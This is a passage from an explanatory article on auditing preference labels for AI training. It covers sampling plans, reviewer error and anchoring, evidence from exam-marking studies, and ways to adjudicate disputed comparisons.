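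These sizes come from solving the paper's equations again, because its published sizes do not match its stated targets. Its plan for the relaxed setting, 425 checks with up to 8 errors allowed, would reject about half the batches with a 2% error rate. Its sample sizes for two real datasets fit better if the consumer's risk was half the stated value. The method is standard and sound, but a team should calculate its own plan rather than copy one.

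The 20% risk means that the team will accept one in five of the batches whose error rate is 5%. It does not mean that one in five accepted batches is bad. (A similar misreading appears at one point in the paper.) The share of accepted batches that are bad depends on what the vendor usually delivers. Suppose every batch has an error rate of either 2% (good) or 5% (bad). If one batch in ten is bad, about 2% of the accepted batches will be bad. If nine in ten are bad, about 65% of the accepted batches will be bad, even though the reviewer follows the same plan.

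#### Stopping early

Under a single sampling plan, a reviewer who finds no errors in the first 100 of 175 labels should still check the other 75, because stopping whenever the results look good changes the risk of a wrong decision. Double and sequential plans allow early stopping and account for it when calculating that risk.

A double plan that meets the same relaxed targets starts with the reviewer checking 105 labels. She accepts the batch if she finds 2 errors or fewer and rejects it if she finds 8 or more. If she finds 3 to 7, she checks another 105 labels and accepts the batch if the total number of errors is no more than 7.

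In a sequential plan, the reviewer decides after every label whether to accept the batch, reject it or keep checking. She keeps a score that starts at 1. Each correct label multiplies the score by 0.95/0.98, because a correct label is slightly less likely in a batch with 5% errors than in one with 2%. Each error multiplies it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5. She accepts the batch when the score falls to about 0.21 and rejects it when the score reaches 16. With no errors, she can accept after 51 checks, and with one error after 81. If the fourth error comes within the first 32 checks, she rejects the batch. To avoid checking a borderline batch indefinitely, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues recommend stopping at the sample size of the single plan and using that plan's limit to decide.

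The average number of checks for a batch of 1,000 comes out as follows, with the sequential figures from an approximate formula:

| Plan | 1% errors | 2% errors | 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 175 | 175 | 175 |
| Double, both samples always completed | 113 | 142 | 186 |
| Sequential | about 70 | about 110 | about 120 |

By comparison, estimating the error rate to within 2 percentage points would take about 200 checks if the team expected 2% errors, and somewhat over 300 if it expected 5%. These figures broadly agree with Klie, Haladjian and colleagues' estimate that acceptance sampling reduces the number of checks by up to half. The double plan takes fewer checks on good batches but slightly more on bad ones, unless the reviewer also stops as soon as the eighth error appears.

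They also simulated the plans on two datasets with known errors. In CoNLL 2003, where 6.4% of sentences contained an error, almost every sample led to rejection. Under the strict setting, the sequential plan needed 92 checks on average, compared with 585 for the single plan. In the IMDB film reviews, where 2.0% of labels were wrong, the strict setting gave inconclusive results because 2.0% lies between that setting's two rates. The sequential plan still needed fewer checks, averaging 462 against 682. Early stopping therefore helps most when a batch is clearly good or clearly bad. The paper leaves trials in real annotation projects for future work.

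A sequential plan also requires someone to put the whole batch in random order before the review begins, and the reviewer to check labels in that order. If she can skip difficult comparisons or choose the next one, the calculated risks no longer apply.

### Choosing which labels to check

A simple random sample is the safest choice when the team wants one figure for the whole batch. But it may contain very few of the labels the team worries about most. If 3% of comparisons involve medical advice, a sample of 175 will contain about five of them.

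Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the batch into groups, or strata, and drawing a random sample from each. A team can usefully divide preference data by rater, prompt type, week and perhaps stated strength of preference. But 50 raters, five prompt types and four weeks make 1,000 combinations, so a team auditing 175 labels can't cover them all. It can still give each rater, each prompt type and each week its share of the sample.

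The team can also check risky groups more heavily, provided it corrects for this afterwards. Imagine that 100 of 1,000 comparisons include legal claims, like the email to the landlord, and that the reviewer checks 50 of these and 50 of the rest. She finds 10 errors among the legal comparisons and 1 among the others. The raw error rate is 11 in 100, or 11%, but legal comparisons make up half the sample and only a tenth of the batch. Weighting each group by its true size gives

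0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% = 3.8%

So the legal comparisons need attention, but the error rate for the whole batch is much lower than the raw figure. Acceptance plans like the 175-label one assume an ordinary random sample, so a team should not apply their limits to the raw count from an audit weighted towards risky items.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, used this kind of correction in an audit of 1,507 software-security tasks. A language model labeled each task twice. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and human experts settled the other 107. The researchers then reviewed 90 of the 1,400 agreed labels blind, taking more from the groups they considered risky. They corrected two, for a raw error rate of 2.2%, or 0.85% after weighting for the uneven sampling. Across all 1,400 labels, the raw rate would mean about 31 errors and the weighted rate about 12.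 Either estimate could be far off because the review found only two errors, but the weighting clearly matters. It also matters that they checked labels on which both rounds agreed, since the same model can make the same mistake twice.

Many teams review only flagged labels, which corrects false alarms but not errors that nobody flagged. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven volunteers spent about two years examining 400,000 scanned documents to decide whether each belonged in its assigned category. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" answer and a sample of the "yes" answers. Without that sample, the project would have had no way to find documents that volunteers had wrongly approved. Similarly, a preference team that reviews only comparisons on which raters disagree misses the errors on which they agree. Reviewing a small random sample of the agreed comparisons would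 help.

Stratifying by time is useful because guidelines, prompts and models change during a project. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises researchers who label text with language models to spread their audit sets across time periods, with labels in the same proportions as in the full collection. It recommends 50 to 100 items for some tasks. That would be a small sample for estimating a low error rate, but this audit set has a different purpose. The researchers keep the items fixed and rerun them whenever something changes.

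In *OMIBench*, Chen, Luan and colleagues (2026) combined several of these ideas to audit a test of more than 1,300 Olympiad problems. Each week they drew a random 5% of the examples that annotators had labeled or changed, stratified by problem type, difficulty and whether the item was new or revised. Senior reviewers re-evaluated these examples without knowing who had worked on them. Hiding the annotator's name removes one source of favoritism but is a weaker protection than hiding the annotation.

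The design is good, but the samples are small. Five percent of 1,300 is 65 items, and each weekly sample would be smaller still if the work was spread over many weeks. Even if all 65 checks found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 4.5%, and the uncertainty would be greater within each of the four subjects and several levels of difficulty. Chen and colleagues had already put every problem through an independent audit, so a weekly 5% seems reasonable as a second safeguard against gross failures. A team with 1,000 comparisons and no other review would probably learn little from the same 5%.

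### Errors that come from a few raters

Errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 50 raters label 20 comparisons each, 48 of them make no mistakes, and the other two click at random. On clear comparisons, random clicks are wrong about half the time, so about 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, or 2%. Under the plan with 175 checks, the team would accept this batch 95% of the time. That decision is correct in the sense that 98% of the labels are fine, but the team would keep paying two people to guess.

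The way the reviewer picks 200 labels to check greatly affects her chance of missing all 20 errors. If she draws the labels at random from the whole batch, that chance is about 1%. If she instead picks ten raters and checks all 20 labels from each, which is often more convenient, it is about 64%, because she will usually miss both guessers. The formulas for intervals and acceptance plans apply to the first method but not the second.

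The formulas also fail when one mistake produces several wrong labels, as can happen when a team splits a ranking into pairs. For this reason, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues advise sampling whole sentences rather than the individual words or phrases marked in them. The equivalent for preferences is to sample whole rankings.

To judge each rater, the team needs enough checks on each one, so the total grows with the number of raters. On *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset of safety labels, project leads re-evaluated at least 15 of every 100 items, two or three times a week. If a reviewer checks 15 labels from one rater and upholds 12, the rater's score is 80%, but the exact 95% interval runs from roughly 52% to 96%. She could be one of the best raters on the team or not much better than chance. Ranking people by such scores, or paying bonuses on them, would mostly reward luck. After eight weeks of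 15 checks a week, with 96 of 120 labels upheld, the interval narrows to about 72% to 87%, but by then a problem present at the start has lasted two months.

Judging many raters at once raises the number of checks again, because each rater adds another chance of a wrong judgment. Certifying that one rater's error rate is below 5% takes 59 checks without an error. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* divides the permitted risk of a wrong certification among the things being certified. With ten raters, this raises the requirement to 104 checks each, or 1,040 in total.

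Finding people who guess takes far fewer checks than grading everyone. If the team checked five labels per rater, or 250 for 50 raters, and looked more closely at anyone with two or more errors, it would catch about 81% of random clickers and flag fewer than 1% of raters whose true error rate is 2%. Stoica and colleagues used a different method that needs no reviewer once it is set up. They made one in every five sentences a control whose answer they already knew, and kept only workers who got more than 80% of the controls right. This excluded about a tenth of the workers, including some who had passed the entry test carefully and then answered at random.

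### Why preferences need more checks

All of this works well for errors that a reviewer can identify confidently, such as the wrong day in the email to the landlord or a click on the wrong side of the screen. It works much worse if every disagreement with the reviewer counts as an error. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons between summaries. If a careful rater also agrees with the reviewer 73% of the time, the five-check test would single out about 41% of careful raters.

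Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study this problem for preference labels. In their model, a rater judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. Her chance of agreeing with an expert is then

P(agree) = 1/2 + c × η / 2

where c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert tend to favor the same response. If both have clear and similar preferences, c is close to 1. If most comparisons are close calls, c is close to zero, and careful work looks almost the same as guessing.

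If we take the 73% agreement from OpenAI's project as the rate for a fully careful rater, c is 0.46. A rater who guesses on one comparison in five would then agree 68.4% of the time, which is less than 5 points lower. To detect that gap with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging the careful rater and a 20% risk of missing the one who guesses, a reviewer would need to check about 600 of each person's labels.

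Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more general calculation. They estimated preference probabilities for four datasets and calculated how many checks per rater an ideal test, which uses the true probabilities, would need. Three of the datasets required between 100 and 500. The fourth, from the Skywork project, required far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean examining several hundred of them, and Liu and colleagues point out that a company with that many expert hours could have the experts do the labeling. The exact numbers are uncertain because the estimates use reward models as stand-ins for real people's preferences. Real reviewers would probably need more checks than the ideal test because they don't know the true probabilities.

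Their alternative is to give the rater some comparisons twice and check whether she makes the same choice, which avoids penalizing her for having different taste from the expert. This should need fewer checks if careful raters nearly always repeat their choices. For example, if a careful rater repeats 90% of them, about 100 repeated comparisons would be enough to detect someone who guesses on one in five, with the same risks as before. But in the small experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. If that were typical of careful raters, the team would need over 1,000 repeats per person, more than when checking against the expert. The 68% may include some careless answers, so a team should measure how often its own good raters repeat their choices before relying on this method.

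For preference data, acceptance sampling works best for definite errors. A team could count only factual errors, broken instructions and clear guideline violations towards the limit of 6 in 175, and record differences of taste separately. If it counts both together, it has to set the acceptable rate near the rate at which careful people disagree, perhaps 27%, and will need many more checks to detect a problem.

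## What does an audit measure if the reviewer can be wrong?

Audit sample sizes are usually calculated as if the reviewer recognizes every bad label and leaves every good one alone. Neither label reviewers nor factory inspectors are that accurate. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* names the two mistakes an inspector can make, rejecting a good item and passing a defective one. *An investigation of the effects of two types of inspector error*, a thesis on industrial sampling, observes that people generally run inspections without allowing for either. According to Quality Magazine, the quality expert Joseph Juran considered inspecting every item only about 87% effective. The statistician W. Edwards Deming complained in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that the verdict on an item too often depends more on how it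 was inspected than on how it was made.

### How review can add errors

Two figures describe a reviewer: the share of bad labels she catches and the share of good labels she overturns by mistake. Together with the true error rate, they determine the overturn rate:

overturn rate = error rate × share of bad labels caught + (1 − error rate) × share of good labels overturned

If 50 of 1,000 comparisons have bad labels, a reviewer who catches 80% of bad labels but also overturns 10% of good ones will overturn 40 bad labels and 95 good ones. Her overturn rate is 13.5%, nearly three times the true error rate of 5%, and about 70% of the labels she overturned were good. If the team replaces every overturned label with her choice, it fixes 40 labels and introduces 95 errors. With the 10 bad labels she missed, the batch now has 105 errors, so review has raised the error rate from 5% to 10.5%.

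If the same reviewer checks a batch of 1,000 labels of which 25% are bad, she overturns 200 of the 250 bad labels and 75 of the 750 good ones, an overturn rate of 27.5%. Replacing the overturned labels lowers the error rate from 25% to 12.5%. She is as careful as before, but this batch has more bad labels to catch and fewer good ones to overturn by mistake.

Replacing labels helps when more than half of the overturned labels really were bad. For this reviewer, that requires an error rate above

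0.10 / (0.10 + 0.80) = 11%

or, in general, the share of good labels overturned divided by the sum of the two shares. A team that hires better raters can therefore turn a useful review layer into a harmful one without changing anything about the review. (The calculation assumes two options and no ties. On a longer scale, a reviewer can also replace one bad label with another.)

The same reviewer makes an acceptance plan useless. If the plan allows 6 errors in 175 checks, she will overturn an average of 17 or 18 labels in a batch with no errors, and the team will almost always reject the batch.

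A team that knew both figures could work backwards to the true error rate:

error rate = (overturn rate − share of good labels overturned) / (share of bad labels caught − share of good labels overturned)

In the first batch, this gives an error rate of (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 5%. But the estimate changes a lot if we are slightly wrong about the reviewer. If she overturns 12% of good labels rather than 10%, the same overturn rate implies an error rate of about 2%, and if she overturns 8%, it implies nearly 8%.

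Both figures also depend on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. The workers caught 82% of the miscopied numbers, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those that broke a rule in the instructions. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction, and 79% of the workers rejected it. A preference reviewer may likewise be good at noticing that an email gives the wrong day and poor at applying a rule about legal claims, so a single catch rate for all errors could mislead the team.

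### What changes when the reviewer sees the label

Many review tools show the reviewer the rater's choice next to the comparison. This can lead to anchoring, where a judgment someone has already seen influences the one they are about to make. Exam boards have studied this effect for decades because they routinely ask one examiner to check another's work.

For *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (1979), Murphy had two senior examiners re-mark 200 exam scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. The new marks differed from the original ones by an average of 2.74 marks when the examiners could see the original marks and 5.51 when they could not, according to *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) by Ofqual, England's exams regulator.

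Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, made the same comparison with 200 scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English. In each subject, two senior or experienced examiners re-marked 100 scripts each with the original marks visible and another 100 blind:

| Subject | Same mark as original, blind | Same mark, visible | Average difference, blind | Average difference, visible |
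|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Greek (60 marks) | 17% | 50% | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| English (40 marks) | 3% | 36% | 5.64 | 1.84 |

Closer agreement can be good because, as Vidal Rodeiro points out, the first examiner's comments may draw attention to a strength that the second would have overlooked. The average marks in English are more worrying. The two senior examiners gave 3.2 marks more than the original examiners when marking blind, but only about 0.7 more when they could see the original marks. They apparently had a more generous standard and mostly set it aside once they saw those marks. An audit with visible marks would have largely concealed the difference in standards. With only two such examiners per subject, the exact size of the gap is unreliable, but it is in the same direction as Murphy's result. Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour either way, so seeing the original marks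 did not save time.

There was also more scope for anchoring in English, where examiners judge quality, than in Greek, where they mostly look for specified answers. *Examiners' annotations* cites the psychologist Donald Laming's suggestion that earlier annotations sway examiners where the mark scheme leaves them uncertain. Preference guidelines often leave reviewers uncertain, so anchoring may be at least as strong there, though none of these studies tested this.

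Text annotators are also drawn to labels produced by software. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) worked with five students trained for two months in grammatical analysis. For each of 360 sentences, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and two computer programs produced one each. Three other students each corrected one of these analyses without knowing its source, and the fifth ranked the corrected versions where they differed.

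Both programs analyzed about 82% of words correctly when scored against the version that began with a student, but each reached 88–89% when scored against the corrected version of its own output. So the reviewers had let through many choices that a person starting from scratch would not have made, even though the review form required an explicit decision on every word. The judges preferred the student's version in 57–64% of disagreements, and in 74–85% of those where a reviewer had approved a choice peculiar to one program.

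Other results are more mixed. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators accepted around 70% of suggested labels, and this share did not grow as they worked. The paper concludes that they remained critical, but the suggestions could have influenced them from the start without changing the rate. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found that suggestions biased experts towards the model's labels. After the suggestions stopped, the effect faded in one of the two fields but persisted in the other. The deliberately ambiguous task in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) is probably the closest to preference labeling. Crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions in that task, and the paper leaves open whether experts would resist better.

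Making disagreement more work has a similar effect. In a study by Beck and colleagues, workers rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, when they had to enter the right figure for each one they rejected. Accuracy hardly changed, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without. If a review tool requires a written reason for overturning a label but not for upholding it, reviewers will probably overturn fewer labels, regardless of the labels' quality.

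### Should the blind reviewer's answer replace the label?

If seeing the label makes a reviewer reluctant to disagree, she will catch fewer bad labels and spoil fewer good ones. Suppose that, for the reviewer in the earlier example, the first share falls from 80% to 60% and the second from 10% to 4%. These figures are invented, but they show the trade-off:

| Review | True error rate | Overturn rate | Error rate after replacing labels |
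|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 5% | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Label visible | 5% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| Blind | 25% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Label visible | 25% | 18.0% | 13.0% |

The visible label makes the bad batch look better than it is, but it also prevents most of the damage to the good one.

Ofqual tested this trade-off with 32 senior examiners and 280 scripts from three exams. Examiners reviewed scripts with the original marks visible, re-marked them blind, and finally discussed their blind marks in pairs and agreed on a joint one. As its best estimate of the right mark, Ofqual took the average of all the blind marks for each script. The original marks came within two marks of this estimate for 74% of scripts, and the joint marks for 86%. Visible review came second, and a single blind re-mark did worse than that. This is striking because the estimate was itself an average of single blind marks, which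 should have favored them. (It probably also flattered the joint marks, which came from the same material.)

A plausible explanation is that a visible review draws on two people's judgments, while a single blind re-mark discards the first judgment and adds the second examiner's errors. A preference team can avoid this trade-off by using blind review to measure quality and keeping both labels, instead of automatically replacing the rater's with the reviewer's. Even then, a second opinion may not help. Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* reports that on one 16-mark business studies question, a second examiner lowered the chance of the "correct" grade by about 2 percentage points.

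### Testing the reviewers

A team can test how reliable its reviewers are by giving two of them the same random subsample and hiding the rater's label and each other's answers. Pew Research Center (2020) used a similar method on 57,599 written survey answers. Two more researchers coded each answer independently and agreed with the first coder 94% of the time. Sorting survey answers into categories is easier than judging preferences, on which OpenAI's researchers agreed only 73% of the time.

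If both reviewers are wrong at the same rate x, and their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − x)² + x²

Agreement of 82% then means that each is wrong on about 10% of comparisons, and agreement of 73% means about 16%. The real error rates are probably higher, because reviewers tend to struggle with the same comparisons and may share leanings.

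The team can also send overturned labels to a second reviewer, who should judge them blind, mixed in with labels the first reviewer upheld so she can't tell which were overturned. If she has the same skill as the first reviewer and makes independent mistakes, she would confirm only about 42 of the 135 overturns (31%) in the batch with 5% bad labels, and 61% in the batch with 25%. For reviewers like these, overturns correct as many labels as they spoil when the second reviewer confirms 45% of them. A team that finds a much lower rate should stop replacing labels on the basis of one reviewer's judgment.

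Requiring both reviewers to reject a label before changing it would also limit the harm. In the first batch, the error rate would fall from 5% to about 2.8% instead of rising to 10.5%. But if both reviewers overturn the same correct labels because they prefer long responses, the second check prevents few of the first reviewer's mistakes.

Neither test reveals bad labels that both reviewers miss. The team can measure these by planting comparisons with known answers, as exam boards do with pre-marked scripts. Bramley, in *Quantifying marker agreement* (2007), reserves the word "accuracy" for cases where the chief examiner's mark can legitimately count as correct, and suggests an admittedly arbitrary limit of questions worth up to three marks. For preferences, suitable planted errors include labels that favor a response with an obvious factual error, or clicks on the wrong side of the screen.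 The team should also plant clearly good labels, since a reviewer who overturned everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A reviewer who catches 48 of 60 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 89%.

### What "wrong" can mean when taste decides

The overturn-rate formula only makes sense if each label is already good or bad before anyone reviews it. If the rater chose the firm email to the landlord and the reviewer likes short ones, the overturn rate measures how far their tastes differ. If raters and reviewers agree about as often as OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other, a reviewer who records her own preference might overturn 27% of the labels from careful raters. Even if she also caught 80% of real errors, replacing the labels she overturned would help only in batches where more than about 25% of labels were bad.

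Exam boards in England had a similar problem. Ofqual reports that in 2014, more than 80% of the mark changes after a review were small enough to be legitimate differences between equally skilled examiners. Since summer 2016, Ofqual has allowed a change only where there was a marking error. Ofqual (2019) wrote in a blog post that boards should not replace one legitimate mark with another. Suppose the original examiner gave an answer 3 marks and the reviewer would have given 4. The 3 stands if the two read an ambiguous phrase differently, but it becomes a 4 if the original examiner missed a point that deserved credit.

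A preference reviewer can apply the same test by asking whether a careful rater following the guidelines could have chosen this response, not whether she would choose it herself. A choice of response B passes if the rater preferred its firm tone, but not if the rater missed the wrong day. The reviewer may have to ask the rater which happened.

Written instructions may not be enough to get reviewers to leave justifiable marks unchanged. In Ofqual's questionnaire, 28 of 31 senior examiners agreed that they left a mark alone if they could justify it, yet they were divided on whether they marked everything again and gave the candidate the new mark. When Ofqual applied an automatic rule that discarded all changes of up to three marks, the results moved further from its best estimates, which suggests that some of the small changes had corrected real errors.

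*Review of double marking research* (2014) describes combining two examiners' marks as an acknowledgement that examiners can legitimately differ and that a student may not have one true score. A team that wants to know what a range of people prefer can likewise count the reviewer's answer as one more preference.

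## Who should settle a disputed comparison, and how?

When two raters choose different emails for the tenant, a team can ask a third rater to vote, let a senior reviewer decide, have the two raters talk until they agree, or have them write down their reasons and vote again. All four are forms of adjudication, and teams often use one as a fallback for another. Whichever method they use, teams usually adjudicate only when two labels differ, so they miss errors that both raters make.

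### What a disagreement catches

Suppose two raters independently label 1,000 comparisons that each have a right answer, and each rater is right 80% of the time. They are both right on 640 comparisons and both wrong on 40, and they differ on the other 320, which go to an adjudicator. Nobody reviews the 680 labels they agree on, although 40 of them (5.9%) are wrong.

An adjudicator who is right 90% of the time settles 288 of the 320 disputes correctly, so the final accuracy is

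0.64 + 0.32 × 0.90 = 92.8%

Of the 72 remaining errors, 40 are in labels that nobody disputed, so even a perfect adjudicator could not raise accuracy above 96%. An adjudicator who chose at random would leave accuracy at 80%, which the team could have achieved with one rater and half the effort.

The two raters in this example make independent errors, but real raters probably don't, since they may share biases. The table shows what happens if the raters' errors are correlated, with each rater still right 80% of the time and the adjudicator 90%. A correlation of 0 means independent errors, and 1 means the raters always go wrong on the same comparisons.

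| Correlation between errors | Comparisons escalated | Agreed labels that are wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 5.9% | 92.8% |
| 0.3 | 22.4% | 11.3% | 89.0% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 14.3% | 86.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 80% |

As raters' errors become more alike, the raters agree more often and the adjudicator has fewer disputes to settle, so the project seems to be improving while the labels get worse.

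This can happen even without a shared prejudice, because some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose raters are right on 95% of the easy half of the batch and 65% of the hard half, which still averages 80%. About 8.6% of the agreed labels are then wrong, and 83% of the disputes come from the hard half. The adjudicator's average accuracy is also misleading, because she mostly sees hard comparisons. If she is right on 98% of easy ones and 82% of hard ones, an average of 90%, the final accuracy is just under 90%, not 92.8%.

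The Test of Spoken English used this trigger, sending a candidate's answers to a third rater when the first two ratings were too far apart. Myford and Wolfe (2002), in *When raters disagree, then what*, analyzed the test's April 1997 scoring session with software that looks for ratings out of line with the overall pattern. They concluded that the procedure was worth having but often missed other anomalous ratings. For example, two unusually strict raters can give the same candidate a low score without triggering a third rating. Myford and Wolfe recommended that experts also review the suspect profiles the software flags.

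Besides sampling comparisons that raters agreed on, a preference team can escalate those where every rater is unsure. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tests how safely AI tutors treat students. As one check, two doctoral students labeled the tutors' answers "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". They settled disagreements by discussion, but if both chose "unsure", a third reviewer decided. A rule that escalated only disagreements would not have sent those answers to the third reviewer.

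### An extra rater and a majority

The simplest way to break a tie is to give the comparison to a third rater of the same rank and take the majority. She should see the prompt and both responses, but not the first two raters' labels. If she is also right 80% of the time and her errors are independent of theirs, the final accuracy is 89.6%, compared with 92.8% for the better adjudicator. Asking her only when the first two disagree gives the same final labels as collecting three judgments on every comparison, but takes about 2,320 judgments per 1,000 comparisons instead of 3,000.

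Voting avoids deference because raters don't know what the others chose. It is much less useful when the raters differ in taste. Suppose 60% of a large pool of raters prefer the firm email to the landlord and 40% prefer the friendly one. A majority of three raters would choose the firm email about 65% of the time. Two separate teams of three would produce opposite labels 46% of the time, compared with 48% for two single raters. A third vote therefore produces a label that still depends largely on who happened to be working.

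Hill (2001), in *Analyses of the Adjudication of Writing Essays*, found something similar in real data from Pennsylvania's school tests. More than 1,500 students each wrote four essays, and two separate teams of three scorers marked every essay on five aspects of writing. Because each team's third scorer had already marked every essay, Hill could apply different adjudication rules and see whether the two teams reached the same result. Essays have no answer key, so Hill could measure consistency but not correctness.

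The strictest rule brought in the third scorer whenever the first two differed on any of the five aspects, which happened on 79% of papers. The results hardly changed:

| | No adjudication | Third scorer after any difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two teams' scores | .85 | .85 |
| Average difference between their scores | 2.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Papers passed by one team and failed by the other | 14.0% | 13.3% |

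For every 1,000 papers, each team did 790 extra readings, and the two teams together avoided about seven contradictory verdicts. The share of papers on which the teams came within two points of each other rose from 56% to 68%, but most of that gain arose because the rule almost always produced even totals, which makes scores look closer. When Hill rounded the unadjudicated scores in the same way, the gain shrank to 4 percentage points.

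Narrower rules gave more benefit for each extra reading. When the third scorer read only papers that one scorer had passed and the other had failed, 18% of papers needed another reading and the teams reached opposite verdicts on 13%. Without adjudication, they reached opposite verdicts on 14% or 18%, depending on whether a paper needed one passing score or two. Combining three essays per student had a larger effect, reducing opposite verdicts to 8–9% of students under every rule, including no adjudication. The most and least consistent rules then differed by four students out of 1,719.

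This supports the choice of OpenAI's summarization team, which usually collected labels on new comparisons rather than extra labels on old ones. However, two differing essay scores can be averaged, while two opposite choices between emails leave only a tie. A third vote may help more with preferences than it did with essays, at least where one of the raters has made a definite mistake.

#### How many options there are

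The number of answer options affects how often a vote settles a disagreement. In one stage of the project by Hazra and colleagues, 24 crowdworkers judged whether each student's question posed the risk assigned to it, answering "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure". Each item received three votes, and two matching votes settled it. If all three differed, the item went to a senior researcher with expertise in how people learn.

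The paper reports that 152 of 3,600 items, or 4.2%, were escalated to the researcher. But it also says that 24 workers judged 150 items each, which would give 3,600 judgments and only 1,200 items with three votes each. In that case the share would be 12.7%. Either way, the share understates how often the workers disagreed, because two-to-one votes never reached the researcher. For instance, two workers thought that "Can you check if my reasoning is correct?" did not pose the assigned risk, one thought it did, and the majority decision stood.

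A preference team can't copy this trigger if its raters choose between A and B with no ties. Three votes between two options always produce a majority, so nothing would go to the senior researcher. The team would need another trigger, such as any split vote, or two raters marking opposite responses as "much better".

#### How to combine the votes

On a longer scale, the team also has to decide how to use the third score. Suppose two examiners give an essay 2 and 4, a third gives it 4, and the pass mark is 3.5. The essay fails if the board averages the first two scores (3) or all three (3.3). It passes with a 4 if the board drops the score furthest from the others or uses the third examiner's score alone.

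*The relation between score resolution methods and interrater reliability* (Johnson et al., 2000) compared four methods that testing agencies commonly used to resolve differing scores. It found that the choice of method may change how many papers pass, and that some methods may inflate the agreement between raters. In the example, once the board drops the 2, the two remaining scores are identical, so the examiners seem to agree perfectly. Nvidia's rule of keeping the three closest judgments has the same effect on preference data.

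Another option is to give more accurate raters more weight. Suppose two raters who are each right 65% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. A simple majority picks A, but if the raters' errors are independent and both answers were equally likely beforehand, B has a 72% chance of being right (odds of 9 to about 3.4). Klie and colleagues describe a standard version of this idea, the Dawid-Skene model. It estimates how often each annotator confuses each label with another and weights their votes accordingly. The model can work without an answer key: it starts from provisional labels, estimates each annotator's reliability from them, and then revises the labels and the estimates in turn.

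Such methods can produce better labels than a majority vote, though majority voting is often hard to beat. Of the dataset papers in the survey, only two used Dawid-Skene to settle labels, and a third that tried a similar method got better results from a majority vote. When the labels are preferences, these methods may also give less weight to a careful rater with unusual taste, because without an answer key they estimate reliability from how often raters agree with each other.

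#### When only some comparisons get a second label

Many teams collect a second label on only part of their data. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* warns that settling differences in such cases can make exams unfair, because candidates whose answers get a second reading are treated differently from the rest. Preference labels don't decide who passes an exam, but settling disputes in only part of the data still leaves two standards in one dataset. If a team double-labels 10% of comparisons and adjudicates the disputes, the earlier figures give 92.8% accuracy on that part and 80% on the rest, or 81.3% overall. The team would be wrong to report the accuracy of the adjudicated part as that of the whole dataset. It would probably do more good to use the double-labeled part mainly to find where raters differ, and then fix the instructions for everyone.

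### A senior reviewer who decides alone

Many teams let someone with more authority choose the label instead of counting votes. This is quick and gives a consistent answer. Unlike a vote, it also provides a person who can explain the decision and turn it into a rule. It can work very well for tasks with a right answer if the reviewer knows more than the raters.

Teams differ in how much they show the reviewer. She may see only the comparison, the comparison with both labels but no names, or everything, including who chose what and why. A reviewer who sees only the comparison may miss an error that a rater spotted, such as a wrong date, while one who sees the names may side with the person she trusts or the more senior one. A sensible compromise is for her to judge the comparison blind, then read the raters' reasons without names and record whether she changed her mind, so the team can see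 whether the reasons affect her decisions.

Raters find it harder to avoid deferring when they know that a particular reviewer will have the last word. They may begin to choose what they expect her to choose, which reduces disputes without improving the labels. If the guidelines leave some choices to taste, the whole team can drift towards her preferences. Rotating the role between several reviewers would help, as would occasionally giving two of them the same dispute.

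The reviewer's taste matters even more when agreement is low. If two raters agree on only 55% of comparisons, she alone determines 45% of the final labels. In *AEGIX PULSE*, Zhao, Chen and Chen (2026) had people rate social-media posts written by an AI system, with a third reviewer to adjudicate. Agreement between the original reviewers was poor, and the human ratings did not consistently support an AI judge's results. The researchers plan to write clearer scoring criteria, calibrate reviewers and bring in additional independent groups. That seems right, since adjudicating existing disputes does not prevent new ones.

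Fatigue can also make a reviewer less accurate. With two raters who are each right 80% of the time, a batch of 10,000 comparisons produces 3,200 disputes. The undergraduates who worked for Hazra and colleagues took about 2.5 minutes to label an exchange. At that speed, one reviewer would need 133 hours, or more than three working weeks, to settle every dispute. If tiredness reduces her accuracy on disputes from 90% to 75%, the final accuracy of the batch drops to 88%, slightly below what a third ordinary rater would have achieved. Teams therefore have good reason to limit how many disputes one person settles in a day, and to repeat a few earlier ones to see whether her answers change.

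### Discussion until consensus

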